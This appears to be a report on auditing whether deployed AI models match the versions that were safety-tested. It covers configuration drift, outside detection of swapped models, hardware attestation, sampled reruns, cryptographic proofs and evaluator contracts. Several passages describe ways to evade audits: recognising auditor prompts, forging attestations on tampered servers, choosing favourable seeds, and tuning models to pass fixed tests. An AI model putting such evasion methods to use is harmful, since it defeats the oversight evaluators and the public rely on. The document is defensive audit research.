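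### The layers of a deployed system

The weights are only one part of what a customer uses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that current rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes after release happen in the software around them.

| Layer | How the test and the service can differ |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further after the test |
| Numerical precision | The evaluator tests weights stored at 16 bits each; customers get 8 or 4 bits, which is cheaper to run |
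| System prompt (hidden instructions sent before the user's message) | The developer adds or removes a line |
| Filters that block dangerous requests or answers | The evaluator tests with them off, or one cloud host adds its own |
| Routing | The service sends some requests to a smaller model |
| Tools and settings | Customers get web search, or a lower default for how long the model reasons |

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that limited answer length. Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set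 of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far various changes moved the behaviour of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, on coding tasks. Three configurations that an honest provider might use, such as switching reasoning off, moved it by 4.6 to 13.5 units on a standardised scale. Three altered versions of the weights, including one that no longer refused harmful requests, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1 units. An auditor who watched only how the model wrote code could therefore be alarmed by a harmless setting and overlook the loss of refusals.

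### Product names, aliases, snapshots and hashes

Safety reports and APIs refer to models by several kinds of name, and some of them are much more precise than others.

| Kind of name | Example | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | GPT-5 | Almost anything, since it covers a whole family of models |
| Alias | deepseek-chat | The provider points it at newer models |
| Snapshot | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | The model should stay fixed, if the provider keeps its word |
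| Content hash | 64 characters, for SHA-256 | Nothing that the hash covers |

DeepSeek moved the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Nobody can reliably tell from a name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, but shorter names from before the 4.6 generation, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, are aliases that point to a dated snapshot. Anthropic has said it typically moves aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. An evaluator who uses an alias throughout a two-week test could test two models without knowing it.

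Relying on a snapshot name still means trusting the developer, because the developer's server supplies both the name and the answer. Checking a content hash means recomputing it from the weights, which a customer who receives only answers cannot do.

### What nine developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall studied whether outsiders can link published safety evaluations to the models in service. They scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, and used four more questions to score seven companies that host other developers' models. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. When every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

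| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1 of 9, partially |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

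Published safety scores can be hard to link to the model in use, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI's system card, a report that includes safety scores for several GPT-5 variants, calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor could make a reasonable guess from the date, but would still not know which system prompt or filters OpenAI had used in the tests.

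Anthropic received the partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some with safeguards removed. Reporting the highest figure is cautious, but the auditor needs to know which snapshot produced it.

The standard in the last row of the table is hard to meet. Even if OpenAI had named the exact snapshot in its system card, outsiders would have had to trust that its servers were running that snapshot. Naming it would still be an easy improvement, because an auditor could then at least identify a mismatch between the developer's own statements.

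Replicate, one of the hosts, comes closest to the standard. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. This slightly overstates what a customer who sees only answers can verify, because the customer still relies on Replicate to run the version it names. But Replicate shows that a commercial service can give every version a permanent identifier, and a developer with secret weights could publish a hash without revealing them.

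A study of public documents cannot show what developers record internally. OpenAI may well have a register that ties every score in the GPT-5 card to a checkpoint hash, and Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score in their study is not evidence of misconduct. Their zeros mean the public can't link published scores to checkpoints, so an auditor with better access should begin by asking for the internal register. The low nonzero counts are less certain than the zeros. For example, the paper gives both three and four as the number of developers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models.

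### Recording the whole configuration

Each run record should already hold the model name the evaluator requested and the one the server returned. If the evaluator had to use an alias, it should also ask the developer which snapshot the alias pointed to on the day of the run. The evaluator should record the host too, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

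The developer should then list everything that shaped the model's answers:

- hashes of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the routing rules, the tool definitions and the serving software
- plain values for precision, reasoning effort, token budget and sampling settings

A single hash of this list identifies the configuration, and the evaluator can seal it with the transcripts. Short items such as a secret system prompt need a salt. If routing can send a request to any of three models, the list must include all three and the rule for choosing among them.

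At release the developer makes a second list, and the auditor compares the two line by line. Some differences are reasonable. Evaluators often switch filters off when they test for dangerous abilities, to learn what a user could do after getting past them. If the model cannot complete the tasks in a hacking test with its filters off, that result is still reassuring about a service with filters on. It would be much less reassuring if the filters were on during the test but off in the service.

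Changing the precision of the weights, for example to 8-bit, changes their hash completely even if it barely affects behaviour, so an auditor cannot match the two versions by hash alone. The developer can record the hash of the original weights, the exact conversion program and settings, and the hash of the result. If the conversion gives the same output every time, an auditor with access can have the developer repeat it and check that the hashes match. A match shows that the 8-bit weights came from the original, but someone still has to test whether they behave like it.

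A developer could also write an accurate hash list for the tested model and a false one for the release. To check the release list, the auditor can choose a few serving machines, ask to watch staff compute the hashes on them, and compare the list with deployment logs. Stronger proof of which model ran requires secure hardware.

### Which changes call for a new test

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers for three responses. A jump in ability beyond a set threshold, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing would require disclosure within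 a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as examples.

The difficulty is that a developer discovers a jump in ability only by testing for it. A component change should therefore prompt a short test as well as a disclosure. Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind, and now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For a safety claim, the auditor and developer could agree on something like this before release:

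| Change since the last full evaluation | Response |
|---|---|
| Further training, or merging with another model | Full evaluation |
| Lower precision, or a new system prompt, reasoning default or routing rule | Short fixed set of safety tests; full evaluation if the results move |
| New tools or a larger token budget | Repeat the tests of any ability that these could extend |
| A weaker or missing filter | Repeat the tests of the safeguards |
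| New machines or serving software | Compare outputs with the old service; investigate a lasting difference |

Developers should compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. If they compare it only with the version before it, twenty small changes can add up to a large one without any single comparison crossing the threshold. Developers may also tune a model to pass a fixed set of tests, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones.

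### Detecting a change from outside

Once a model is on sale, an auditor can look for changes by sending it prompts, without any help from the developer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from commercial services with answers from the original public weights. They measured the similarity of two answers, k, by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculated

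D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are separate answers from the original model, q and q′ are separate answers from the service, and E is the average. If the two models are the same, D is zero apart from chance. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, D is positive. To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. A real difference should produce a D larger than nearly all the shuffled values.

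The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or hidden watermarks when it used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and it flagged 11 as different from the original weights. If all 31 services had used the original weights, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two by chance.

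Later methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its first token. This method can detect a single step of further training. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. The method works only on services that reveal those probabilities, and 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway did so.

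Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. With random sampling turned off, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. In 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog recording that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was part of that reasoning.

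For closed models, an auditor should get the comparison sample from the safety test itself. The outside evaluator can mix comparison prompts in with its ordinary questions, keep the answers, and send the same prompts from a customer account after release. A mismatch could reveal that the developer had supplied a better-behaved checkpoint for the test than the one it released. The developer needs to provide at least one test session with the release settings, because differences in filters and system prompts could otherwise cause a mismatch even when the checkpoint is the same.

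### Where outside tests stop

An alarm shows only that something changed. The log-probability method can't distinguish new weights from new machines. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Legitimate changes to settings cause a more serious problem. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that the provider has substituted another model, and proposes comparing an agent's choice of tools instead. When Lu and colleagues tried that method, it also produced too many false positives in all 18 of their experimental conditions. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies the same underlying mistake, comparing a service with only one configuration of the model the provider claims to run.

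To reduce false accusations, Lu and colleagues make the provider's permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor samples the genuine model in each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% of honest audits to 1.4%. With only one reference configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-accusation rate for models with public weights from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect.

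The method separated genuine services from substitutes almost perfectly in most settings, but it often missed models made by blending the genuine weights with a small share of a closely related model's weights. For closed models, Lu and colleagues got their reference answers from the developer's own service. That works for catching a dishonest reseller, but it can't show that the developer is serving the model it tested.

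A provider can also try to avoid detection by substituting another model for only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* describes as the hard case. It can also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. When the provider did this with half of the special identification prompts in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, detection of the two hardest substitutes fell to 15% and 10%. Realistic prompts make audits harder to recognise. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real software issues.

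Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling compressed models from the originals. They suggest secure hardware for stronger proof, but it works only if the provider agrees to use it.

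## Checking results on hardware the developer owns

An auditor who cannot take the weights away has three ways to check how the developer's machines produced a result. A chip in the machine can sign a statement of which model and test the machine ran. The auditor can have a random sample of the runs repeated. Or the developer can give the auditor a hash of the model beforehand and later supply a mathematical proof that the same model produced the recorded answer.

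### Attested runs

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. The processor encrypts this part's memory with keys that the owner's operating system never holds. Phones use small ones to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent out larger ones as "confidential computing".

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Anyone who sends test questions through a developer's server reveals them to the developer, who could train the next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* says this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and not on the fully hidden one.

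Hardware attestation is a statement signed by a chip about which code and data it loaded. An attested test would run like this:

1. The machine starts the protected environment, and the processor hashes the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a private key that traces back to the manufacturer.
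3. The auditor makes three checks, which Bicakci sets out: the signature leads back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches software the auditor has approved, and the random number is the one just sent. The last check stops a developer from presenting an old statement.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the protected environment can open them.
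5. The software inside hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and has the processor sign those hashes together with the result.

The processor takes its measurement before the weights arrive, so the auditor relies on the approved software to hash the weights correctly in step 5. The auditor therefore needs to build that software independently from its source code and confirm that the build produces the same measurement.

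### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. They wanted to tie each result to an exact model and an approved test, while keeping the weights secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. They also wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the set-up, no data to carry over between users' sessions, and customers to be able to confirm later that an answer came from the audited model. Their threat model covers attackers who control the network or have physical access to the machine, but not those who only block messages.

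In their design, each session creates a new encryption key, and the developer and auditor use it to send in their material. The test runs in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the test's code can interfere with the measuring. The environment then publishes the signed score to a public log. A developer could not quietly repeat the test until the score improved, because the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for every session. (The published protocol omits some protection against replayed messages that a real system would need.)

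The environment can compress a model and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the small one came from the large one. It can also attach a signed statement to each answer a customer receives, linking the answer to the model and its audit score. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that gave outsiders a way like this to verify which model it was serving.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; XSum, a news summarization test; and ToxicChat, a test for toxic replies.

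| | Protected, 4 processor cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with the unprotected processor. At the paper's prices, the protected run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, and the protection roughly doubled the price. At 1.84 tokens per second, one such machine would need about 45 years to produce the 2.6 billion tokens in the evidence file from the earlier example.

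A worse limitation for an auditor is that the environment releases only a total score, without transcripts. METR's reviewers could not have halved their estimate for GPT-5.4 if they had seen only a total. The environment could instead encrypt the transcripts for the auditor and include their Merkle root in the signed statement, which would add little overhead.

### Speed and size on newer chips

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. The overhead on newer chips is much lower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, changing only whether protection was on or off. With protection on, models ran about 1–3% slower when the software was well configured and 30–40% slower on standard software. Each instruction sent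 to a protected GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and standard software sends many small instructions. Training ran 10–13% slower with protection on.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they have some interest in reporting a small slowdown. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* is no more neutral, but its results are similar, with throughput falling by 1.0–7.5% on a model with 397 billion parameters. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen test settings reached that level.

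Model size is now a bigger obstacle than speed. One protected machine can use up to eight GPUs, and eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, too little for the 2-terabyte, trillion-parameter checkpoint in the earlier hashing example. The developer would have to use 8-bit weights, chips with more memory, or several protected machines working together. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the multi-machine option and expect it to be harder.

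Neither speed test examined whether the protection works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that research and development is still needed before anyone can prove, well enough for regulatory use, that a specific safety evaluation ran on an AI chip.

### When the developer can open the machine

Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud company's software and staff. The company has a reputation to lose and usually guards its buildings well. In an audit, the developer being examined may own both the building and the server, which would give it the physical access needed to tamper with the hardware.

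In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, it let someone with physical access to a server defeat the latest protected environments from Intel and AMD. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on those environments, so the attack also broke GPU attestation. A developer willing to tamper with its own server could, in principle, present a valid attestation for a run that took place outside the protected environment. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

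The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of the product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. AMD has not applied this rule strictly, since its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access.

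NVIDIA had promised slightly more. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and exclude "sophisticated" ones. But the GPU shares its work with an Intel or AMD processor, so the whole machine can be no better protected than that processor is.

A year later, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that the weakness remained. They used a small, cheap device to interfere with protected environments on Intel and AMD servers, and forged attestations on the Intel servers.

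Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers, but they published before the TEE.fail attack. Their prototype avoids part of the problem because it runs in Amazon's data centres, where an AI developer can't open the server it rents. The auditor then has to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware, runs the data centres and has invested in Anthropic.

Even in a well-guarded building, attestation has another weakness, which is that it identifies the software but not which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a genuine server and then sent its data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.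 For an evaluator, the obvious danger is sending secret test questions to the wrong machine.

Attestation is still useful on a developer's own hardware. It stops an engineer who has only a password from swapping the checkpoint, and it catches accidental mix-ups. To defeat it, someone would have to physically tamper with a server, which is harder to explain afterwards than a missing file. The auditor can make tampering riskier by choosing the server at random on the day of the test, inspecting it and sealing the case.

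### Repeating a sample of the runs

Re-running an evaluation needs no special chip. The developer first gives the auditor the sealed transcripts and the checkpoint's hash. The auditor then picks transcripts at random, watches the developer's staff load the checkpoint and compute its hash, and has them rerun the same prompts under the recorded settings. Repeating 50 of 1,300 similar runs takes about 4% of the original computing. If 5% of the transcripts were altered, the sampling formula gives a 92% chance that the 50 include at least one altered transcript.

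The auditor should also control the randomness. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. A developer that chose its own seeds could try several and keep one that led to a harmless answer, and every later re-run would reproduce that answer. To prevent this, the software can derive every seed from the random number the auditor supplies to start the hash chain.

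Who controls the machine used for the rerun also matters, because software written by the developer could look up the old answer and return it without running the model. The auditor can ask for a freshly installed machine with no access to the stored transcripts, and supply the comparison software.

The repeats can also take place inside a protected environment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking both training and use of a private model. The provider records hashes as it works, and the client requests that randomly chosen blocks of the computation be repeated where neither side can interfere. In one setting, when a provider had replaced 75% of the model's layers, the system caught it 79.6% of the time. For most kinds of cheating, the false-alarm rate is zero by design, because a hash that the provider made up will not match the real computation. The exception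 is tampering with the weights, where the client has to decide whether a small numerical difference is innocent.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Even with the same weights, prompt and seed, a second run may not match the first, because computers round their numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 1,000, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

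A GPU keeps more digits but adds millions of numbers, and the order in which it adds them depends on how it divides the work. Servers handle requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change that division, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was.

The differences are tiny and usually don't affect which token the software picks. But sometimes two tokens are almost tied, and a rounding difference can then change which one is picked. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes how one changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model bases each token on the ones before it. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 2,000-token answer would have an 82% chance of coming out identical, and a 2-million-token transcript would have practically zero chance.

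Developers can remove this variation by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the relevant parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fixed-order software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a test on a smaller model for work that normally took 26.

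With fixed-order software, an auditor can compare hashes of the answers, and a difference of even one character means something changed. The developer must have run the original test with the same software on the same type of chip, so the two sides need to agree on both beforehand.

### Comparing answers that do not match exactly

When exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor can feed the recorded answer back into the checkpoint and check whether it would have produced each token given everything before it. One odd token then counts as one mismatch and doesn't cause mismatches in the rest. This is also much faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once.

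*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a test that uses the original seed. Fixing the seed almost completely determines each token, so a provider that ran a different model soon produces tokens that don't match the re-run. From 300 tokens of output, the test separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the genuine one with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that it would rate a random sample from the compressed model as more suspicious than one from the genuine model over 99.9% of the time. The provider does no extra computation, because the test uses the answer itself as evidence.

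The method requires a reference copy that the auditor trusts. The auditor can download one if the model's weights are public. If the weights are secret, only the developer has a copy, so the precautions about who controls the machine apply again.

*IMMACULATE* instead compares each run with a hypothetical one that uses perfect arithmetic. Honest runs differ from it by small, predictable amounts, while runs of a swapped or heavily compressed model differ by more. The auditor can then use honest runs to set the alarm threshold, rather than guess how much difference is too much.

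Without the seed or the model's probabilities, an auditor has to compare the text of the answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) presents a way to test whether another model took over partway through a conversation, by comparing each reply with fresh replies from the claimed model. In 340 conversations with no switch, a test set to a 5% false-alarm rate had an actual rate of 2–7%, depending on the set-up. When it was set to 1%, the actual rate was 0–2%.

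| Share of later replies from a substitute | Detected after eight replies |
|---|---|
| 25% | 35–36% |
| 50% | 78–79% |
| 100% | 100% |

In that experiment, up to 11% of honest conversations also set off the alarm, more than the intended 5%. At that rate, an auditor who tests hundreds of transcripts will wrongly accuse the developer many times. It's better to treat an alarm as a reason to repeat that run under closer control, and to draw conclusions from the number of alarms across the whole sample.

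*Contagious Fingerprints* found that scores from a text classifier indicate which model is answering, while scores based on the model's probabilities also change with exactly how it is served. An auditor would therefore use the classifier to check for a swapped checkpoint and the probabilities to check for undisclosed compression.

### Long agent runs

These checks work best for question-and-answer tests. In a hacking test, the model may issue hundreds of commands, and each result affects what it does next. By the time of the audit, a website may have changed, a software package may have a new version, and a password may have expired. A scan that took two seconds the first time may take five the next, and the harness may cut it off. If many agents worked at once, as in the Hugging Face attack, an auditor rerunning one of them would also have to reproduce what the others were doing.

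The evaluator can make some of this repeatable by saving an image of the test environment before the run, blocking internet access and replacing the clock with a simulated one. This works better for self-contained puzzles than for realistic tests, which are often realistic because of the live parts these steps remove.

The auditor can also replay the transcript without running any tools, by giving the checkpoint the recorded prompts and tool results and checking whether the model would have written what the transcript shows. This works for transcripts of any length, but it doesn't verify the tool results. If somebody had changed "login successful" to "permission denied" during the original run, the model might have given up, and its recorded output would still match the replay. Verifying the tool results requires a separate record, such as the log of a gateway outside the developer's control.

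### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an AI test, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model on the auditor's prompt. A program turns the calculation into a system of equations that holds only if every step was done correctly, and uses it to produce a short proof. The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning anything about the weights, and needn't trust the chip maker or the building's owner.

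The proof is difficult to produce because it has to account for every arithmetic operation the model does, roughly two per active parameter for every token. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's rounded decimals and approximate some of its functions. The proof then applies to the converted model, which may differ slightly from the one customers use.

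zkLLM, a research system published in 2024, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to parameter count, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per pass, and a long transcript would need many such proofs. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving a pass still takes far longer than running it. Bicakci, writing in April 2026, calls proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) also recommends protected hardware as the more efficient alternative.

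Proofs may become useful sooner for small parts of an audit. A developer could prove that a small filter model blocked a particular request, or prove a few randomly chosen steps of a long answer. The developer could still choose a random seed that gives a favorable result unless the auditor supplied the seed.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a pass shows | Cost | What the auditor still has to trust |
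|---|---|---|---|
| Attested run | This model and this test gave this result | 1–3% slower if well configured, 30–40% on standard software | The chip maker, and anyone who can open the machine |
| Repeated sample | The checkpoint gives the recorded answers, or very similar ones | Computing for the sample, plus staff time | The machine that does the repeating, and the recorded tool results |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights gave this exact output | Hours or more per answer for the largest models | The proof software and its mathematics |

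None of these methods would reveal a test that the developer ran elsewhere and did not disclose. For most audits, the repeated sample is the sensible place to start, because it works on existing machines and can begin with 50 transcripts. Attestation is a good addition where the developer already has suitable chips.

### Using a machine that neither side controls

Most of the remaining doubts come from the developer's control of the machine, so another option is to run the test elsewhere. A third party could host a server in a locked room, using hardware that the auditor ordered directly from the supplier. The developer would bring the weights on an encrypted drive, and both sides would seal the cabinet, as nuclear inspectors seal their cameras. After the test, both would watch the host erase the machine.

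Developers have good reason to dislike this, because each extra building gives thieves another place to steal the weights. Their serving software may also need weeks of work before it runs on a standard server. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement, in which a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive information at the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But they also think audits that could rule out serious deception by the company are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

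A protected environment on a neutral machine would address both sides' concerns better than either measure alone. Encryption would protect the weights from the host's staff, and the locked room would keep the developer away from the hardware. A dishonest host with physical access could still try to steal the weights, so the developer would need a say in choosing the host. The auditor would still have to compare the delivered checkpoint's hash with the developer's release list.

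## Terms for handing over the evidence

Nearly every check described so far needs the developer's consent. Somebody at the company has to send the root on the day of the test, open the scheduler's records, or load a checkpoint while the auditor watches. A contract usually determines whether the developer must do these things, so a bad clause can break the chain of custody as thoroughly as a missing signature.

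### Contracts before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI's confidential information included its unreleased models, everything those models produced, and the terms of the contract. The definition of an unreleased model covered individual snapshots, so an evaluator who had tested an early checkpoint that was never released could need permission to show anyone the transcripts, even if they were alarming.

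In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the main argument for this, which is that many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, and evaluators have mostly tested models from outside.

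On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes more of the terms. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

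| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilot | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, records and transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk work |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Candid, direct, one-to-one |
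| Devices and premises | Laptops and offices from Anthropic | For Transluce, devices and workspace from OpenAI | The same physical spaces and tools as senior staff |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and no veto | For Transluce, intellectual property and other non-public information | Time-limited, and only for a short list of critical interests |

The four OpenAI agreements differ a good deal. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has six weeks from early December. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it would be less useful to outsiders judging OpenAI's claims than the other three agreements.

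Critics say the pilot falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. The critics are right that the pilot falls short of the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the pilot still gives outsiders more than the 2025 contracts did.

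### Who chooses the data, and who can search for it

A developer that selects transcripts can unintentionally leave out important ones, as OpenAI did with its keyword search in the Hugging Face investigation. The contract should therefore specify a selection rule, such as every run of a named test between two dates, and let the auditor watch the developer apply it.

METR's agreement with OpenAI gives the auditor considerable control over which evidence it examines. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, sample the run's checkpoints and records, and set its own priorities within the run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) If METR draws the sample itself from a full list, it can estimate how much it has missed. But because OpenAI chose the run, the results will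 not support a claim about the company's other training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises "a large number of transcripts" and "select" internal evaluations but gives no rule for choosing either. As a useful substitute, Transluce has secured the right to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can see where evidence is missing even without knowing what it contains.

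It's better still if the auditor can search the developer's systems directly through a read-only account. The system should log the auditor's searches too, because an auditor is also a custodian and may later have to show that it changed nothing. It's reasonable to limit the account's access to customer conversations, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter makes an exception for them.

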